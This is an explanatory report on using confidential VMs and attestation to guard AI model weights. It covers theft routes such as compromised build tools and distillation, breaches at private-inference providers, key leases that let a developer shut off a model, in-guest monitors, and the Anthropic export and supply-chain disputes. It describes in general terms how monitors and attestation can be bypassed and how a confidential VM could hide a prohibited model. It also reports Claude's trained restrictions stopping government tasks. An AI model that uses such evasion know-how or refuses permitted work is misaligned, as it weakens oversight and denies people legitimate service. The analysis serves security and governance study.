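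An attacker can achieve the same result without a willing insider by changing the program while a computer is compiling it. The developer then unknowingly approves the measurement of the altered version. One way to make such a change is to compromise the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk which found that build tools for Intel's SGX were downloading components over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could replace them. An independent rebuild from the same source would expose many such changes, but not if both builders used the same compromised compiler.

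The last route, distillation, needs no break-in. Someone sends a model many prompts and trains another model on its answers. The copy isn't exact but may still be worth having. From SL3 up, RAND recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns of queries and blocking them. This conflicts with keeping prompts private, because a developer that can't read customers' prompts can't check them for distillation. The developer could put an automatic monitor in the measured image, but its staff couldn't read the prompts the monitor flagged.

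### Three places to run a model

How much these remaining routes matter depends on who runs the server and who guards it.

| | Developer's own data centre | Rented cloud | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the host | Developer | Cloud provider | Customer |
| Who guards the building | Developer | Cloud provider | Customer |
| Whom a confidential VM keeps out | The developer's administrators and intruders on the host | The provider's administrators and intruders on the host | The customer |
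| What remains if the hardware protection fails | The developer's guards, network limits and staff checks | The provider's guards and its reputation | A contract |

In its own data centre, the developer can use every measure RAND recommends. One of those at SL4 is a hardware limit on how much data can leave the protected area, for instance through low-bandwidth cables. RAND suggests capping a year's output at about 5% of the size of the weights. For the one-terabyte model:

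0.05 × 1,000 GB = 50 GB a year

50 GB ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1,600 bytes a second

At that rate, copying out the whole model would take 20 years. But text takes about four bytes a token, so the model could produce only about 400 tokens a second for all its users combined. A single B300 running a much smaller model produced ten times as many in the tests of confidential mode. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits were practical, and RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

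A confidential VM is one of several defences against weight theft. It helps against an intruder who has taken over the host, but the developer's staff may be able to approve the code it runs, and the weights usually exist in plaintext when training ends. To address the plaintext problem, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy once the encrypted one is ready or training the model inside a TEE.

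A developer that rents cloud servers gives up control of the building and the host, though the provider has its own reasons to keep thieves out. RAND suspected that standard cloud services couldn't meet SL4, but that a more specialised service might. SL4 calls for at least a separate room for the developer's hardware.

The protection also depends on where the key service runs. The cloud provider's own key service is usually the most convenient choice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account in that cloud, finds the encrypted weights, and edits the key service's policy to allow decryption. This attack bypasses both the confidential VM and its attestation. Running the key service on the developer's own machine avoids this attack, but such a service is harder to build securely, and its traffic has to cross the internet.

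Large developers also rent from several clouds. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to work with Amazon, Google and Microsoft in November 2025, and that it runs its models on three families of chips. elsiejang1 argues that weights are only as safe as the least secure chip or data centre that holds them. A developer that protects its weights well on NVIDIA GPUs could still have them stolen from another type of accelerator.

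Protection depends most on the hardware when the weights are on the customer's premises. The developer can't choose the cables, restrict who enters the room or trust the access logs. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each able to work even if all the others fail. In the running example, the suspected thief controls the host, the network and the guards, so the processor and GPU are essentially the only layer.

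On-premises deployment is also the setting most exposed to physical attack. The customer can fit an interposer openly, spend months practising on an identical server, and try again after a failure. RAND lists it as one of the five environments where developers need to protect models, but RAND's SL4 condition on physical attacks is hardest to meet there.

### Protecting prompts is a different task

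Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide confidential inference, which means running a trained model privately, into two aspects. The data aspect protects prompts and answers, and the model aspect protects the weights. A system can provide either without the other.

The same hardware can protect both prompts and model weights, because both sit in the same guest's memory. A user who wants to keep a prompt from the developer, among others, checks the attestation report before sending it. When the weights need protection, the developer checks the report before releasing the key, and the likeliest thief may be the user. A service that protects only weights may let the provider read every prompt. One that protects only prompts doesn't have to deliver the weights encrypted or withhold the key from the host, so its record of protecting prompts is some evidence about the shared hardware and software but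 can't show that its weights are safe.

### The record of private inference providers

Several smaller companies sell private inference, promising that only the attested code in a TEE can read a user's prompts. Most of the public evidence on how such systems perform in daily use comes from these companies. Andrew Miller, who has audited one of the services as a volunteer, describes failures at three of them. Each weakness was in how the company used the hardware or in the software around it.

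The first came to light when the researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only private inference. The breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and the attacker had got in through a monitoring dashboard that the TEE did not protect. An outside developer had reported similar problems before. Phala had been getting most of its traffic, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, from OpenRouter, and received none from it after 11 November.

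At NEAR AI, the TEE was on, but an attacker got inside it. NEAR used SGLang, an open-source serving program whose function for updating a model's weights could run incoming data as code. The function was therefore meant to require an administrator's password, but NEAR had never set one. Between 6 and 8 November, the attacker used a second bug, in NEAR's own proxy, to reach one of SGLang's administrative functions from outside and run malicious code.

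The NEAR case matters most for weights. The attacker's code ran inside the protected machine, where it could have read secret weights as easily as prompts. The launch measurement would not have changed, because NEAR had approved the vulnerable software. The auditing company teemoon flagged the missing password in August and noted in September that only the proxy prevented access, but it missed the flaw in the proxy and the function that could run code.

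Venice, the third company, resells access to models running in TEEs. The key used to encrypt each answer travels outside the encrypted part of the message, and Venice's server rewrites it on every request. An insider at Venice could therefore substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews of the code since March, including Miller's own, had not found this flaw.

Miller found only one professional audit of the software these companies share, from 2025, and no bug bounty programme for it. The companies are small, with TEE providers together handling at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so a large developer with a full security team might do better. Outsiders found so many faults partly because the companies' code and attestation evidence were unusually open. Even so, a developer's secret serving software would have similar bugs, and fewer people would be looking for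 them.

### What the larger companies offer

According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Miller describes it as a guarantee about users' data. It could also add protection for OpenAI's weights if the guests run in other companies' data centres, but Miller's account does not show that OpenAI releases its weights only to attested guests.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has gone further with Model Vault, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) describes an encrypted version launched in September. It runs in a confidential VM on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP, with NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can read customers' data, and that every answer comes with an attestation report. The company plans to publish the full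 serving software so that auditors can check it for leaks.

Model Vault uses the same kind of hardware as the running example, but Cohere presents the product as protection for the customer's data. The hardware should also stop the cloud provider from reading the weights in memory. The provider might still be able to get them some other way, depending on how Cohere stores and delivers the model, which Kerner doesn't cover.

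Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design covers both aspects. It releases the weight key much as the broker in the running example does. The guest's program is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, because anyone with the image could extract them. All parties can therefore inspect the code without seeing the model. The design explicitly includes deployment on a customer's premises, but it is a guide to building such a system and doesn't show that Anthropic's own services use one.

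In December 2026, Anthropic allowed customers to run its Claude models in their own data centres for the first time. The models run in AWS AI Factories, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds inside a customer's facility. According to Wheatley's *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (2026), the available models include Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Claude Fable available in a limited number of regions. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way.

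Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the customer supplies the space and power, and AWS installs and operates everything else. This resembles the running example, but the customer has much less control. The hardware includes Nitro v7, the latest version of Amazon's system for isolating workloads. Amazon says Nitro v7 provides "Zero Operator Access" for the Trainium chips and NVIDIA GPUs, and that AWS meets security requirements set by Anthropic.

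The announcement doesn't mention a confidential VM, SEV-SNP or TDX. Zero operator access, as Amazon describes it, keeps AWS and Anthropic away from the customer's data. According to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*, Amazon connects it with Anthropic's decision to let Claude run outside its usual clouds, calling Nitro v7 one of the reasons Anthropic agreed. But Amazon hasn't explained how the weights arrive, who holds their key, or what would happen if the customer opened a server.

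On the public evidence, then, the security of the weights depends mainly on AWS running the machines. AWS runs the hypervisor, which leaves the customer with only custody of the building. This is a real improvement on the running example, where the operator has both roles. The published software attacks on SEV-SNP and the interposer attacks both require control of the host, so a customer with only physical access couldn't carry them out as described. The customer would first have to break into AWS's system or recruit someone who runs it.

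The arrangement also requires Anthropic to trust AWS much more than the developer in the example trusts its customer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders find it hard to verify limits on an operator's access. They note that AWS had the security company NCC Group review its claims about Nitro, but that review dates from 2023, before Nitro v7.

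## Can it be used to control a deployed model?

With a confidential VM, a developer can choose which software receives the weights, and a lease on the weight key lets the developer stop the model within a set time. This gives the developer some control over how the model runs on a customer's server, but not over what the customer does with the answers.

Governments might want similar control, either to enforce their own rules or to check that other countries are keeping an agreement. The hardware would serve a different purpose in each case, because different parties would hold the keys and distrust each other.

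| Aim | Who would hold the keys | What attestation could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer enforces a licence | The developer, or a custodian it chooses | A registered server runs the approved software | What the customer does with the answers |
| A government enforces a rule | The developer, acting under orders, or a public agency | A declared server runs software with the required safeguards | Whether the safeguards work, or whether other copies exist |
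| States check an agreement | Probably several parties jointly | Declared chips run the agreed software | What undeclared chips are doing |

### Licence terms

A licence term is easy to enforce if the guest's own software can check it. Suppose the customer in the example pays for a million prompts a month. The developer can put a counter in the measured image and have the guest report the count whenever it renews its lease. The broker should keep the running total, because the customer could replace a total saved on the server's disk with an older copy.

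*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes tying licensed weights to a particular device, so that a copy won't run anywhere else. The developer's broker achieves much the same effect by checking the chip identifier, as long as nobody extracts the weights.

Terms about purpose are much harder to enforce. Suppose the licence forbids surveillance of private citizens. A request to summarise a thousand text messages might come from a researcher who has the senders' consent or from an agency spying on them, and the guest receives the same prompt in both cases. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests but must otherwise rely on the contract.

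### Government rules

A government doesn't need its own keys if it can give orders to the developer that holds them. The government may also want evidence about where the weights are and who guards them.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration rescinded, would have required such evidence. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule banned exports of the most capable models' weights to arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia. Elsewhere, only companies based in a top tier of countries could store these weights, and only in data centres that met strict standards for cybersecurity, physical security and staff.

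Attestation could have helped with the cybersecurity standard by showing a server's firmware version and whether its memory protections were on, but it could not have shown where the company was based, how it vetted its staff or who could enter the building.

### Agreements between states

If two states are rivals, neither would let the other hold the keys. They would also disagree about the hardware, because attestation depends on root keys that belong to AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, all American companies. A rival of the United States would have to trust attestation reports that the US government might be able to forge by pressuring one of these companies.

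*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, describes limits based on computing power. An agreement could cap either the total number of operations or the number per second. Suppose it banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations. In Yin and Wang's tests, a B300 GPU performed about 1.57 × 10^15 operations a second, so one GPU would need:

10^26 ÷ (1.57 × 10^15) ≈ 6.4 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 2,000 years

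A training run that takes ten thousand chips about 74 days would take a server with eight chips about 250 years. A treaty on training would therefore apply mainly to large data centres. The customer's single server would matter only if the treaty also covered running a finished model.

Attestation covers only the machines that a state chooses to declare. A state could provide valid reports from every declared server and train a prohibited model on undeclared ones. Inspectors would therefore also need to know how many AI chips the state has and where they are, which is why *How to Catch a GPU* also covers chip tracking, on-site inspections and export controls. It assesses only whether such measures are technically feasible, not whether states would accept them.

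### The case for building rules into chips

Some researchers want to go beyond confidential VMs and build regulatory controls into AI chips. They call these controls hardware-enabled mechanisms.

The main argument for hardware-based verification is that other forms of inspection would reveal too little. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones. The evidence has to come from the chips or from something attached to them.

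The most developed proposal is the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the difficulty of finding an institution that all the major powers would trust, and proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would act as the trusted third party. The mechanism could confirm that a chip was following the agreed rules without revealing what else the chip was doing, and its operators could update the rules as the technology changed.

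A flexHEG could block a job, which a confidential VM can't do. AMD's processor reports which software a guest started with, but it will run any software, with or without attestation. A chip with a flexHEG could be set to stop when someone tried to use it for something the agreement prohibits.

States could also use the mechanism without this power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes an agreement in which the chips only verify compliance. If a state broke the rules or stopped providing evidence, it would face retaliation by other means, and the other states would probably stop complying too. This version seems more realistic because a fault or a dispute could not switch off a country's computers.

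None of this is ready, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* expects development and deployment to take several years. It suggests that the US government could use its defence production powers to make NVIDIA prioritise the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours a secure processor beside the AI chip in the near term, because designing one that all sides trust should be much easier than redesigning the AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges hardware-level governance feasible in principle but uneven in practice. It warns that the opportunity depends on a few companies making most advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last.

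### Physical attacks, keys and open weights

A state that owns its data centres can attack the hardware in private and spend far more than the researchers who broke TDX with $159 of parts. Once it had extracted a signing key, it could produce reports describing permitted work while the chips did something else. Inspectors could open servers at random to look for interposers, but the state could extract the key, remove the interposer and keep using the key. This is a serious objection to relying on today's confidential computing for a treaty. A flexHEG would face the same attackers and would need much better physical protection than current servers have.

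Another objection is that the keys concentrate power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts an international authority's ability to update the rules remotely as a strength. But the same ability would let that authority, or anyone who took it over, impose new rules on every chip at once.

Splitting the keys gives only partial protection. If n parties hold shares and k of them must approve an action, then k parties acting together can misuse the system, and n − k + 1 can block it. With five states and a threshold of three, any three can impose a rule or block one. Requiring all five to agree would prevent a majority from abusing its power over the rules. But if the chips also needed regular permission from all five to keep running, any one state could shut them all down by withholding its approval.

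A key broker cannot control openly released weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model in an ordinary virtual machine, without attestation or a lease. The Diffusion Rule exempted such models. A government that wanted to restrict them would have to control the chips that run them, but smaller models can run on consumer hardware, which *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover.

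### The isolation runs one way

A confidential VM keeps the host out of the guest but does not confine the guest. The RMP stops a guest from writing to other guests' private memory, as an ordinary hypervisor would, but it has no effect on the messages the guest sends. If the model in the example has network access, memory encryption won't stop it from sending an email or attacking another computer.

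The host still supplies the guest's network connection and disks, so the customer can block every address except an approved few, limit how much data leaves, or stop the guest altogether. The developer can't count on the customer to do this, so it has to build any limits it wants, such as which programs the model may run, into the measured image.

The host does lose the ability to inspect the guest. On an ordinary server, an administrator could search a guest's memory for malicious software or examine what a model was doing. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) treats it as essential that no software outside the TEE can observe or change the data inside. Because of this isolation, even a government inspector with the operator's full cooperation would have little to go on except the guest's power use, its memory access patterns and the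 amount of data it sent. Someone running a prohibited model could use a confidential VM to hide it.

SEV-SNP offers no convenient way to give the host only partial access to a guest. The guest's owner could permit debugging at launch, but this would let the host read everything in the guest, including the weights.

### Putting the inspector inside the guest

One reply is to run a monitoring program inside the guest and use attestation to prove that it is there. For the developer's model, this could work as follows:

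1. The developer and the inspector agree on the monitor's source code. Each builds the guest image from it and calculates the same launch measurement.
2. The guest starts with the monitor in its measured image. It hashes the model file while loading it, because the launch measurement doesn't cover the weights.
3. The monitor checks prompts and answers against agreed rules. It produces a short summary in a fixed format, such as the number of requests it blocked.
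4. The guest requests an attestation report that includes a hash of the summary, the weights' hash and a fresh challenge from the inspector.
5. The inspector checks the report and reads the summary, without access to the prompts or the weights.

Bicakci proposes a similar arrangement for public agencies that use AI to help assess grant applications. The agency wants to keep its model secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency followed its own procedure. The guest would therefore sign a record that links the application, the model, the scoring rules and the result. An appeal board could check this record without seeing the model.

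Bicakci also describes attestable audits, in which an auditor runs safety tests inside a TEE. Outsiders can then verify which tests were run on which model and that nobody changed the results. If the hash of the weights from the audit matches the hash from a deployed guest, the customer is running the model that the auditor tested.

This is the best answer to the inspection problem, but it proves less than it may seem to. Bicakci stresses that attestation can show that the right model processed the right input, but not that it made a good decision. Similarly, a monitor that misses a dangerous request will still produce a valid report. An attacker who exploits a bug in the serving software might also disable the monitor, though running the monitor at a more privileged level than the rest of the guest would make this harder. The inspector also still learns nothing about undeclared guests.

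The customer must also accept a program that reads its prompts. US national security agencies allowed a limited monitor in Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's Claude models made for them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the monitor gave prompts a risk score, but it could not intervene and Anthropic could not see the scores.

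### The June withdrawal

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, recounts that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. The letter ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

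The government said it was concerned that someone had got past Fable's safeguards and could use it for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The models returned on 1 July. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) treats the episode as part of a de facto licensing system.

Anthropic could act so fast because it controlled access to the models. If customers had held the weights in plaintext on their own servers, Anthropic could only have asked them to stop. The government could have sent orders to American customers one by one, but might have had no power over those abroad.

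With confidential VMs and 60-minute leases, the result would have been close to what happened. Anthropic's broker would have refused every renewal, and all the guests would have stopped within an hour if the hardware protections held. On 1 July, the broker could have released the keys again to customers, who would already have had the encrypted files. But a customer with a 30-day lease granted on 11 June could have used the model throughout the ban.

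Leases would also have let Anthropic cut off only some servers, such as those registered to foreign companies, by refusing to renew their leases. But the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and attestation identifies only the chip, so it can't show who is using the model. Unless its customers could check every user's nationality, Anthropic would probably have had to stop the American servers as well.

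Putting weights on foreign customers' servers would strengthen the government's legal case, but it would make the government's orders harder to carry out unless the developer used leases. Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, but they never leave Anthropic's servers when customers use a model over the internet, and it is far from clear that such use counts as an export. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos but Major Questions Remain* also distinguishes access to a capability from possession of the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter requires a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the models. That requirement would plainly apply to a company shipping weights to a server abroad.

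A foreign customer would have good reason to worry about such a lease, because the developer's government could use it to shut the model off, and the customer might not know the rules for doing so. Conner notes that the US administration has not published its framework for frontier models, so even which models it covers is unclear.

### The September ruling

A domestic customer may object too, as the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) shows. The Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026, the Department designated the company a supply-chain risk and began removing Claude from its systems.

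An internal memo justified this partly by warning that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a military operation. But the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model once it was deployed on the Department's systems. Anthropic also could not see the Department's prompts or enforce its own usage terms by technical means. The government backed away from the memo's claim, and in August the court ruled for Anthropic on most points.

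On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a parallel designation under a different law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic's influence over Claude was a security risk, but the influence it described did not require remote access. Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A contract disagreement during an overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

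The majority's reading of the law would make a lease look worse. The law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority required no bad motive and took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow something. CCIA is a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but if its account is right, a broker that refuses to renew a lease fits the definition closely. Judge Henderson, dissenting, argued that Congress had meant to stop deceptive sabotage. She objected that the majority's reading would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits that the Department considered unreasonable.

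The ruling may not be final. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

A lease would give a developer the power that the memo warned about and that Anthropic turned out not to have. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the military faces uncertainty when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer's organisation backed the government in the case, but the concern also applies to civilian users. A hospital or an electricity company might refuse a model that its supplier could stop within the hour.

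The two sides could compromise on a longer lease, or on an independent custodian who may refuse renewal only for reasons listed in the contract. The customer could even control renewals itself, which would leave the developer with some protection against theft but no power to revoke access. If the customer rejected all of these, the developer would have to choose between losing the sale and delivering a model it couldn't switch off.
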